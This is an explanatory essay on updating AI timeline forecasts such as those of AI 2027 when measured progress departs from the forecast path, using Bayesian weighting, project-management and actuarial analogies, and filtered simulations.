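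Vague predictions are easier to grade as correct, and readers complained about this in the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading. One pointed out that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without saying how often. Another asked how predictions about Agent-1, a fictional AI system, could be mostly correct when the group's own graph seemed to give it a time horizon of between a week and a month of work, far beyond any real system. A third objected to the verdict that biological weapons capabilities were on track, which was based on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their risk levels. This reader argued that both companies had done so mainly as a precaution. The qualitative grading therefore adds little to the numbers, though it would have been informative if the scenario had gone badly wrong.

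### The higher readings of August 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the indicators and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast and tried 60% as an alternative.

At face value, these figures imply that progress sped up a good deal in 2026. The nine months from April to December 2025, at 65% of the forecast pace, cover 5.9 months of the path. The 16.5 months from April 2025 to mid-August 2026, at 75%, cover 12.4 months. The first seven and a half months of 2026 would then have covered 6.5 months of the path, or 87% of the forecast pace. That pace would be 76% if the August figure were 70%, and 120% if it were 90%. A multiplier measured from the start of the path changes slowly, even when the recent pace changes a lot.

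But the AI Futures Project also changed which predictions it graded. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of sufficient data. It also split research uplift into two estimates, one for publicly available AI systems and one for those that companies use internally. Dropping SWE-bench would raise the average, but dropping the computing predictions, which were on schedule, would probably lower it, so the net effect is hard to guess. If the group had also regraded the February predictions, it could have separated the change in pace from the change in indicators.

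The biggest error in the August set concerned public awareness of AI. The survey the group had chosen as its measure showed no rise, although the group thought people were paying far more attention to AI than a year earlier. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more, arguing that AI forecasters mostly meet people who are already interested in AI. One of the forecasters agreed that outsiders should generally trust the chosen measure over the group's impressions. He also passed on a more basic objection, that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI capabilities advance. He concluded that the group perhaps should have left public awareness out of the calculation, which would have made the measured pace faster and the forecast dates earlier.

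A grade of how well the scenario describes the world should include public awareness, but a forecaster revising her date for AC should use only indicators that help predict when AC will arrive.

### When the starting value or the path is wrong

Research uplift had a multiplier of only 0.17 largely because the group lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. After *AI 2027* came out, METR had reported a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. After this revision, the group's estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning. Second Thoughts took the 0.17 multiplier to mean that uplift was 17% of what the group had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen at about the expected rate but from a lower starting point.

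Suppose the forecast path has AI speeding up research by 20% at the start and 50% at the checkpoint, but the forecaster now estimates that the speedup at the checkpoint is 25%. Measured from her original starting value, the speedup has grown by 5 points instead of the forecast 30, a ratio of 0.17. If she now thinks the true starting value was 2%, it has grown by 23 points, a ratio of 0.77. The second ratio is the better estimate of the pace, because the first also includes her error about the starting level. That error may cause a delay, but it doesn't mean that progress will stay slow. She should report the pace and the starting error separately.

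Lifland's reply caused some confusion because he described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 0.83. But he also called the figure low and explained why, which only makes sense if he meant a multiplier of 0.17. Second Thoughts corrected the post.

Even the revised estimates of uplift are weak. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading noted that nearly all the evidence came from people's reports of their own productivity, which METR's trial had shown to be unreliable. One of the forecasters agreed that better estimates were badly needed and thought the scenario had "arguably" been graded too harshly on this point. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues considered AI-driven acceleration to be ahead of the scenario.

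The forecast path can also be wrong. The group had shared a graph of time horizons that contained an error, so there were two versions of its forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo then found that it grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than AC) arrived in March 2027, the scenario's date. The group's newer model would have given a ratio between these two.

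Publishing both comparisons was the right decision, because the first is a fairer test of what readers saw and the second is a fairer test of the model. But the overall average can use only one of the two values. If there are five equally weighted categories, replacing 0.66 with 1.04 would raise the mean by 7.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole range from 58% to 66%.

The problem gets worse for the end of 2026. By then, the old model's typical run has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. A run of the newer model that the group adjusted to match the scenario's speed has a horizon of about a working year. Assuming 40-hour weeks and a 2,000-hour working year, that is about 17 times as long, or about four doublings. A measured time horizon of several months would be far ahead of the old model's run and behind the newer model's.

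### How much the average can tell a forecaster

Fifteen predictions look like a fair amount of evidence, but many of them depend on the same things. Faster construction of data centres would improve several of the computing entries at once, and investors value AI companies partly by their revenue. If *n* indicators are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

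*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent indicators. Seven indicators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 7/5.8, or about 1.2 independent ones. Grouping the computing entries into one category roughly allows for this, although it does nothing about correlations between categories.

The February grading also had few checkpoints. It covered nine months, and some of its entries came from a single date. This is a particular problem for valuations, which jump when investors agree on a new price. A few months after grading valuation at 44%, Lifland wrote on Second Thoughts that it was about on trend. A reader disagreed, citing official valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and less for Anthropic. Lifland had relied on private share trading, which put both companies slightly above the scenario's $1 trillion. On a log scale, growth from $300 billion to $852 billion is 87% of the predicted growth. Neither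 source supports a pace as slow as 44%, so the February figure seems to have depended heavily on its date.

The 0.19 may partly reflect flaws in SWE-bench Verified. One comment on the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that OpenAI no longer considered the benchmark a good test of the best systems, because some of its tests were faulty and some models had seen solutions during training. Faulty tests can hold scores down near the top of the scale, while prior exposure pushes them up.

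Second Thoughts made a broader criticism of the weights. It argued that research uplift mattered most, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, but that the 65% came mainly from measures with little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo answered that revenue is closely connected to real-world capabilities and had since risen above the path. Second Thoughts agreed that revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology but thought it was low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied, which would fit with companies struggling to put AI to use.

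This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has observed enough cases to estimate the weights. The New York Fed can use many past quarters to estimate how strongly factory shipments predict GDP, but no one has watched several technologies reach AC and recorded which indicators gave the best warning. Other forecasters' results show how much the weights matter. A forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that their December 2024 predictions for 2025 were too high for benchmark scores and far too low for AI revenue. *AI 2027* also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, although its miss on revenue was small. An average that gives more weight to benchmarks will therefore show slower progress in 2025 than one that gives more weight to revenue.

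The scenario describes fairly steady progress until early 2027, when AI research suddenly accelerates. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that accurate predictions about the steady part do not show that the acceleration will follow. The newsletter itself held that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something slower and messier make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland expected useful evidence to appear earlier, if people look for it and interpret it carefully. The objection is justified for most of the 2025 indicators. Revenue of $20 billion is compatible with either view, and only uplift measures the process that is supposed to cause the acceleration.

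Press coverage could make the number seem more meaningful than it was. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) described the February result as progress "toward AGI" at roughly two-thirds of the expected pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental work.) Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged indicators they hoped would move with the distance to AGI, but they had not measured that distance.

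A multiplier below 1 means only that progress was slower than the forecast path, and the same progress may be faster than other forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the general public had all expected less progress than occurred. Those who had expected too much were mostly the leaders of AI companies. He estimates that what these leaders predicted within six months took between six and 18 months, a time ratio between 1 and one third.

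The measured delay can also depend on the reviewer. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from around the start of October 2025, judged the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 substantially correct and put progress about one month behind. If that month had built up over the six months since April, actual progress would have covered five months of the forecast path in six, a pace of 0.83. So early in a forecast, a short delay can be a large fraction of the elapsed time, even though "one month behind" sounds much better than a pace of 0.19 on SWE-bench.

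### Writing checkpoints in advance

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if the forecaster wrote down her checkpoints when she published the forecast. For each indicator she needs a starting value, the path's value at regular dates, and the exact source and version of the data. She should also choose the formula, the scale (raw or logarithmic) and the weight before she sees any results. The invented forecaster could have written in January 2025 that she expected 0.5 units by July 2025, 1 by January 2026, 1.5 by July 2026 and 2 by January 2027. With half-yearly values, she could tell whether a shortfall of 0.7 units built up steadily or came from one bad period.

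Exact dates matter because even forecasters can later read their own path in more than one way. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the scenario's valuation of the leading company "by 2026" as $2.5 trillion. When a reader asked about it on Second Thoughts, Lifland found $3 trillion for December 2026. The two figures may refer to different months, but a table of dated values would have avoided the question.

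She also needs a rule for indicators that stop being useful. A test can become too easy for AI systems within a year or two. *AI 2027* gave no path for the benchmarks that Lifland and Kokotajlo considered most important by 2026, except time horizons, because the others did not exist when the group wrote it. She can add a new indicator as long as she records the date and counts its progress only from then. When she retires an old one, she should keep its last result in the record and report the average with and without it.

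Some forecasters already do part of this. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to register forecasts of that year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and finds three on track, one clearly wrong and the rest open or too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This is especially useful for predictions without numbers, because a pace multiplier can't be calculated for them and a grader could otherwise keep finding reasons not to change the verdict.

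## Turning the observed pace into a new date

By January 2027, the hypothetical forecaster has measured 1.3 units of progress instead of the 2 she had forecast, so 4.7 units remain. Her new date depends on the pace she expects for the rest. She can use one of three rules.

| Rule | Assumption | Pace from January 2027 | New median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the forecast pace | The shortfall was a one-off | 1 unit a year | 2031.7 (September 2031) |
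| Continue at the observed pace | The slow pace is permanent | 0.65 | 2034.2 (March 2034) |
| Weigh the two paces | The evidence is mixed | 0.81 | 2032.8 (October 2032) |

The first rule moves the milestone 8 months later than her original date of January 2031, and the second moves it more than three years later. Keeping the original date would also mean assuming progress of 4.7 units in four years, or about 1.18 units a year, which is faster than she expected before the slow start.

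### Permanent and temporary shocks

Economists have a similar problem after a recession. The economy may grow unusually fast until it returns to its old trend, resume its old growth rate but stay below that trend, or grow more slowly from then on. In the second case, the slowdown is temporary but the lost output is never recovered. A forecaster who calls a slowdown "temporary" should therefore say whether she expects the lost ground to be made up or only the pace to recover. The one-off rule assumes that the pace recovers but the missing 0.7 units are never made up.

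The cause of the shortfall, if she knows it, may settle the choice. A fire that closed the main laboratory for eight months would account for nearly all of the missing 0.7 units, and she could reasonably go back to forecasting 1 unit a year once the laboratory reopened. If researchers had solved the easy problems and found the rest harder than expected, the slow pace would probably continue. Often she will have several partial explanations and no way to tell how much each contributed. She then has to decide how well two years of progress predict progress in later years.

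### How much weight two years deserve

In January 2025 her estimate of the long-run pace, by which she meant the average over the whole distance, had a median of 1 unit a year and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. From here on, the long-run pace means the underlying speed around which the pace varies over shorter periods, and she uses it for the remaining 4.7 units.

Suppose the pace over any two years varies around the long-run pace with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the same as her prior's. If the long-run pace were exactly 1, two-year averages between 0.61 and 1.65 would be ordinary. Her measured 0.65 is inside that range, so it could as easily come from two slow years as from a long-run pace well below 1.

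With normal distributions on the log scale, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Both variances are 0.25, so both precisions are 4. The logarithm of the forecast pace is ln 1 = 0, and that of the observed pace is ln 0.65 = −0.431. The posterior mean is

(4 × 0 + 4 × (−0.431)) / (4 + 4) = −0.215,

and *e*^−0.215 is 0.81 units a year. The precisions add up to 8, so the posterior variance is 1/8 and the log standard deviation is 0.35. At 0.81 units a year, the remaining 4.7 units take 5.8 years, which gives a median date of 2032.8. (The years ahead will also vary around the long-run pace. Including this would widen the range of dates and leave the median about where it is.)

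The general formula needs only two standard deviations. Write τ for the prior's and σ for the scatter of the observed pace around the long-run pace, both on the log scale. The weight on the observation is

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

and the revised estimate is

ln(revised pace) = *w* × ln(observed pace) + (1 − *w*) × ln(forecast pace).

Its log standard deviation is τσ / √(τ² + σ²). Throughout the table, τ is 0.5 and the observed pace is 0.65, and only the scatter changes.

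| Scatter σ | Weight on the observed pace | Revised pace | Revised log standard deviation | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.66 | 0.10 | 2034.1 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.22 | 2033.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 2032.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 2032.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.97 | 0.49 | 2031.8 |

Depending on σ, the same shortfall can therefore justify almost any date between those of the one-off and permanent rules. The one-off rule is the limit as σ becomes very large, and the permanent rule is the limit as σ approaches zero. If her prior and her value for σ are right, the table also lets readers compare the rules' accuracy. Keeping the forecast pace gives a typical error of 0.5 on the log scale, whatever the value of σ, and adopting the observed pace gives a typical error of σ. The weighted estimate's typical error, shown in the fourth column, is smaller than both.

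σ should also include measurement error. If the error in her measurement of two years of progress has a log standard deviation of 0.3, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The weight on the observation then falls from 50% to 42%, and the median moves about two months earlier, to 2032.6.

Ideally she would estimate σ from past data by comparing many two-year periods with the long-run average, but real series are often too short, and what looks like scatter may be a lasting change. METR's doubling time for time horizons, for example, was 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024, which fits either explanation. σ should be large if the difference is scatter, because short periods are then a poor guide to the long run, and small if growth has sped up for good, because the recent period is then the better guide.

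Longer observation helps if the good and bad periods are independent. After a second two-year period, the variance of the average scatter halves and the weight on the observed pace rises to two thirds. If the pace is still 0.65 in January 2029, her median moves later again, to 2033.5, because a slow pace that has lasted is less likely to be a run of bad luck.

The observed pace is a measurement over two years, while the parameter distribution describes what she believes about the long run. She can therefore accept the 0.65 and still put the long-run pace at 0.81. If she made 0.65 the model's new median, she would be assuming that σ is zero. Keeping the old standard deviation of 0.5 as well would contradict that assumption, because data that precise should have left her with almost no uncertainty about the pace.

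The data also change the spread. Her probability that the long-run pace exceeds 1.65 units a year falls from 16% before January 2027 to 2% afterward, while her probability that it is below 0.61 rises from 16% to 21%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes a similar argument about real data. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and when it didn't happen, considered full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely. The author saw a reasonable case that the same data made automation by 2033 more likely, because they gave more reason to trust a fairly fast trend, but did not think this outweighed the evidence against faster progress.

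### How project managers choose

Project managers make this choice using earned value, a method that assigns a planned cost to each piece of work. Suppose a company plans a six-year project that costs $6 million, spread evenly. After two years it has spent $2 million, as planned, but has finished only $1.3 million worth of the planned work. The cost index is the planned cost of the finished work divided by the amount spent, here 0.65.

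Managers then compute an "estimate at completion", which is the money already spent plus an estimate for the remaining $4.7 million of work.

| Assumption | Calculation ($ million) | Estimate at completion |
|---|---|---|
| The overrun was a one-off | 2 + 4.7 | $6.7 million |
| The remaining work overruns at the same rate | 2 + 4.7 / 0.65 | $9.2 million |
| Delay also makes the remaining work more expensive | 2 + 4.7 / (0.65 × 0.65) | $13.1 million |

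The last calculation divides by both the cost index and a schedule index, which is finished work divided by planned work. Managers use this calculation when they must pay for overtime or extra staff to recover lost time. In this example, both indices are 0.65 because the company spent what it planned but finished less work than planned. The calculation therefore counts the same shortfall twice, unless the company intends to pay to recover the lost time.

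The schedule index has another weakness when a project runs late. If the company keeps working at 65% of the planned speed, it will have done $5.2 million of work after eight years. By then the planned work has stopped growing at $6 million, so the index is 5.2/6, or 0.87. The index will keep rising as more work is finished, and it will reach 1 on the day the project ends, more than three years late. This rise makes the project look as if it is recovering, although its speed never changed.

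In 2003 Walt Lipke, an American project manager, proposed a remedy called earned schedule, which applies the time ratio to finished work. The plan calls for $5.2 million of work to be finished after 5.2 years, so the index after eight years is 5.2/8, still 0.65.

Earned schedule measures the pace better but doesn't show whether that pace will continue. Managers can leave the remaining planned time unchanged (the one-off rule) or divide it by the index (the permanent rule). Neither rule is more accurate in general. The one-off rule does better when delays come from isolated events, such as a late delivery, and the permanent rule when the plan was too optimistic about every task.

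### How insurers choose

Insurers have to estimate what one year's accidents will eventually cost, although some claims arrive years later. Suppose an insurer expected $6 million of claims from last year's policies and expected a third of that amount by now, but has received $1.3 million instead of $2 million. It has the same three kinds of numbers as the forecaster, but needs a final total instead of a date.

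The chain ladder method estimates the final total from how claims grew in earlier years. If total claims typically double in the following year, then grow by 25% and finally by 20%, the estimated final total is 2 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 3 times the present one, or $3.9 million. The method ignores the original $6 million forecast and in effect assumes that the remaining claims will be below expectation by the same percentage as the first ones.

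The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method follows the one-off rule, keeping the original expectation for claims that have not yet arrived. The insurer adds two thirds of the expected $6 million to the $1.3 million in claims it has already received and gets $5.3 million.

The methods give very different results when there is little data. Suppose only a twentieth of the claims should have arrived. The chain ladder method multiplies an unexpected $100,000 claim by 20, which raises its estimate by $2 million, while the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate rises by $100,000. The invented forecaster's estimate would have been similarly sensitive in July 2025. With 0.3 units measured instead of 0.5, the permanent rule gives a total of 10 years. If she had measured 0.4 units, it would give 7.5 years, so a difference of 0.1 units would have moved the milestone by two and a half years.

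Insurers can therefore start near the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate and move toward the chain ladder estimate as claims arrive. The Benktander method does this by weighting the chain ladder estimate by the share of claims expected to have arrived so far. If that share is a third, the new estimate is 1/3 × 3.9 + 2/3 × 5.3, or about $4.8 million.

Credibility theory, which actuaries developed for setting premiums, gives a weight with a firmer basis. If an insurer has *n* years of data on a customer, the weight on the customer's own record is

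*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *k*),

where *k* is the variance of one customer's results from year to year divided by the variance between customers' long-run averages. The forecaster's formula is the same one with *k* = σ²/τ² and *n* counted in two-year periods. Her *k* is 1, so her weight is 1/2 after one period and 2/3 after two. The insurer has a large practical advantage, because it can estimate *k* from thousands of customers. She has one milestone and one record of progress, so her *k* is mostly a judgement.

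### The dates behind 65%, 75% and 60%

The AI Futures Project divided the 1.75 years from April 2025 to January 2027 by the pace multiplier to get a new date for full coding automation.

| Pace multiplier | Years from April 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (February 2026) | 2.69 | December 2027 |
| 75% (August 2026) | 2.33 | August 2027 |
| 60% (August 2026, alternative) | 2.92 | March 2028 |

Kokotajlo gave the last two dates as mid-2027 and early 2028. All three dates use the permanent rule, which applies the measured pace to the rest of the path. By mid-August 2026, a pace of 75% had covered 12.4 of the path's 21 months. If the remaining 8.6 months went at full speed, coding automation would arrive in May 2027, only three months before the date in the table. The choice of rule made a bigger difference in February, when the data ran to the end of 2025 and the measured pace was 65%. About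 15 months of the path remained, which would end in April 2027 at full speed and in December 2027 at the measured pace.

Because so little of the scenario's timeline remains, small choices about dates affect the new forecast almost as much as the rule does. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and counting to March instead of January moves the 75% date from August to October.

The forecasters did not simply adopt these dates. In August, Kokotajlo moved the model's AC date one month earlier because of the 75% figure. His resulting median was November 2027, so the model's date was presumably about December. The pace implied August 2027, about four months earlier, so a one-month move gave the pace a weight of about a quarter.

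That small weight seems about right, because much of the evidence was already in the model. The group estimated the AC date in three ways, from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The grading of *AI 2027* relies on the same three measures, with an estimate for uplift. Kokotajlo, who described the methods as independent, was impressed that they agreed and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all of them, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

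His estimate of coding uplift involved the same choice between an observed pace and a more cautious one. He thought AI made engineers about twice as fast and that AC corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The model's simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. To reach AC, that quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings.

Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the long-run trend in Anthropic's capabilities. The group treated its early arrival as a one-off, calculated as if it had been released when the trend predicted, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher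 thought growth was slower.

| Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, from the surveys | 8.5 months | About the end of April 2027 |
| 3.5 months, with Mythos Preview on trend | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months, Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives May 2028 for his settings. The surveys alone would have put AC 13 months sooner. Both corrections are reasonable, especially since employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but neither comes from a formula. A reader can't tell whether 5 months reflects a careful allowance for noise or a reluctance to believe a very early date.

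### Slower growth in computing power and labour

In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this "takeoff" would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would start 11 months later and end about a year and a half later, because a slower pace delays later events more. The takeoff would lengthen from 12 months to about 18.

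They then moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected the growth of training compute and of companies' human workforces to slow down. Both contribute to effective compute, which in the AI Futures Model combines the computing power used to train an AI system with improvements in software. To calculate the new dates, they first switched the slowdown off and adjusted the model's parameters until the takeoff happened at the dates that the 65% pace implied. Then they switched the slowdown back on and read off the results.

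This correction addresses the permanent rule's assumption that whatever drove progress during the measured period will keep growing as before. In the February grading, computing power was mostly on pace while other indicators lagged, so the 65% can't already include a future slowdown in computing power. It therefore makes sense to add that slowdown separately.

A slowdown delays later dates more because it has longer to build up, which is why the end of the takeoff moved further than the start in the invented forecast. Suppose the forecaster's revised pace of 0.81 falls by 5% a year from January 2027. The remaining 4.7 units then take 6.9 years instead of 5.8, a delay of about 13 months. Starting from a pace of 0.65, they take 9.0 years instead of 7.2, a delay of 21 months. The AI Futures Project made a related point when asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast. It said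 that evidence for later dates could make the forecast less certain, partly because it projects slower growth in computing power and labour further into the future.

Epoch AI explains in *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* why it expects computing power to grow more slowly. Larger projects take longer to get from the first decision to a finished product. They also cost so much, and their returns are so uncertain, that investors prefer to expand in steps and check the results of each before paying for the next.

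The size of the delay depends on how closely progress follows computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Within two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Combined with OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, this assumption puts one-month time horizons at 80% reliability seven years later than extending the trend does. Lifland and Kokotajlo's adjustment is only six to twelve months, partly because they forecast takeoff so soon that the slowdown has little time to affect it. Their model also lets AI take over more of the research, which can make up for slower growth in computing power.

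### When the measured pace is fast

The same choice arises when progress is faster than expected. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's systems had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

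That interval is fairly narrow, but it reflects only the uncertainty in METR's measurement of the past year, not how long the pace will last. On the log scale it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16. If measurement error were the only source of error, a forecaster who had expected no change in pace, with the same prior standard deviation of 0.5 as the invented forecaster, would put 91% of the weight on the measurement and expect a future pace of 1.8 times the old rate. If single years also vary around the long-run pace with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the weight falls to 48% and the expected pace to about 1.4 times the old rate.

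METR's explanation of the acceleration supports the higher figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI, whose contribution was growing. A speed-up with that cause should persist, and could increase, as the AI systems improve. It is also evidence against a fixed link between computing power and progress. However, outsiders can't fully check METR's explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

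Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace in a straight line, without further acceleration, and found that SAR was likely by the end of 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, since past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration can shift an exponential forecast a lot. He also thought many forecasters were slow to react to what AI companies had already disclosed.

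### Whether the indicator bears on the milestone

All of these calculations assume that the measured pace is related to the distance to the milestone. In the early grading of *AI 2027*, scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose by 19% of the predicted gain, making it one of the slowest indicators. Epoch AI considered a similar miss in a survey of 421 forecasters and concluded that the group should not change its views much because of it.

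One reason was that nobody had a good explanation for the miss. The forecasters had expected high scores because companies worked hard on this benchmark, its tasks suited the newest AI systems, and scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once they began to climb. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right. It doubted that faulty problems explained the result, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, and the systems it had tested had collectively solved 87% of them. The systems might still have had real weaknesses, or the shortfall might have been chance.

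The survey's other benchmarks also gave no sign of a general slowdown.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
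| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks to fall short. The gain ratio was 1.74 on Cybench and averaged about 1.2 across all five. A forecaster who revised her date based on SWE-bench alone would have moved it in the wrong direction for the set as a whole.

Epoch AI also warned that expecting slow benchmark progress is not the same as expecting advanced AI to arrive late. Someone may expect advanced AI decades from now because they think scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean little. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree largely about how much high scores mean. A surprising score should change a forecaster's date only to the extent that the date relies on benchmarks. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well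 as those who expected it later, so a year of scores did little to show which group's dates were more accurate.

The weighting formula can account for an indicator's loose connection to the milestone by treating it as extra scatter. If the indicator's pace differs from the pace toward the milestone by a log standard deviation of 1.5, a forecaster whose prior has a log standard deviation of 0.5 gives the indicator a weight of 10%. A reading of 0.19 then lowers her estimate of the long-run pace from 1 to 0.85. At a weight of 50%, the same reading would lower the estimate to 0.44 and more than double the remaining time.

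The same discount applies to fast indicators. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. His evidence is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But his measure is closer to the work that an automated coder (AC) would have to do, so a forecaster who wants a date for AC should give it a smaller σ per month of data than she gives a benchmark.

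## Filtering a model's simulations by the new data

The formula that gave the invented forecaster a pace of 0.81 works because she has only one uncertain parameter and uses a bell curve on the log scale for everything. Nobody can write such a formula for the AI Futures Model, because it has 33 parameters and AI progress in it speeds up further AI progress. A forecaster with a model like that can instead simulate thousands of possible futures and keep only the runs that resemble what has happened so far. The dates in those runs are her revised forecast.

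### The procedure on 10,000 runs

Each run needs a simulated measurement as well as an arrival date. The hypothetical forecaster draws 10,000 values of the long-run pace from her original distribution, which has a median of 1 unit a year and a log standard deviation of 0.5. She then multiplies each value by a random factor to simulate the pace she would have measured over 2025 and 2026. The factor represents two years of good or bad luck and has a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5.

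Her real measurement was 0.65, so she keeps the runs in which the simulated measurement is between 0.60 and 0.70. The logarithm of the simulated measurement has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which makes its standard deviation 0.707. The share of runs she keeps is

Φ(ln 0.70 / 0.707) − Φ(ln 0.60 / 0.707) = 0.307 − 0.235 = 0.072,

or about 720 runs. Their median long-run pace is 0.81, the same as the formula gave. She restarts each run from the measured 1.3 units, and with 4.7 units to go the median date is 2032.8. In about 27% of the 720 runs the long-run pace is above 1, and the milestone's first two years were just unlucky.

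Filtering on the wrong quantity is an easy mistake. Suppose she keeps the runs in which the long-run pace itself is between 0.60 and 0.70. She has then treated a noisy two-year measurement as the true pace, which rules out any effect of luck. The median pace is 0.65 and the median date 2034.2, as under the rule that the slowdown is permanent. All the remaining runs have arrival dates between September 2033 and October 2034, so the forecast looks far more certain than two years of data can justify.

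A looser condition can also mislead. If she keeps every run with a measured pace of 0.70 or less, she includes many that went much worse than what actually happened.

| Filter | Runs kept | Median long-run pace | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pace between 0.60 and 0.70 | About 720 | 0.81 | 2032.8 |
| Long-run pace between 0.60 and 0.70 | About 840 | 0.65 | 2034.2 |
| Measured pace of 0.70 or less | About 3,070 | 0.67 | 2034.0 |

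Both mistaken filters keep more runs than the correct one, so a healthy number of survivors doesn't show that a filter is right.

### Tolerances and weights

Statisticians call the procedure approximate Bayesian computation. Population geneticists developed it in the 1990s for models of ancestry that they could simulate but whose likelihoods they could not calculate. "Approximate" refers to the tolerance, here 0.05 on either side of the measurement. A wide tolerance keeps runs that match the data poorly, and a narrow one leaves few runs. Measurement noise is separate from the tolerance and belongs in the simulation, and a forecaster who leaves it out can't make up for it just by picking a convenient tolerance.

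If she can calculate the likelihood, she doesn't need a cut-off. In importance weighting she keeps all the runs and gives each one a weight proportional to the probability of the real measurement in that run. For a run with long-run pace *V*, the weight is

*w* = exp(−(ln 0.65 − ln *V*)² / (2 × 0.5²)).

A run with a long-run pace of 0.65 gets a weight of 1, one with a pace of 1 gets a weight of 0.69, and one with a pace of 2 gets a weight of 0.08. The revised median date is the date by which runs with half the total weight have arrived.

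Weighted runs carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

*n*eff = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ².

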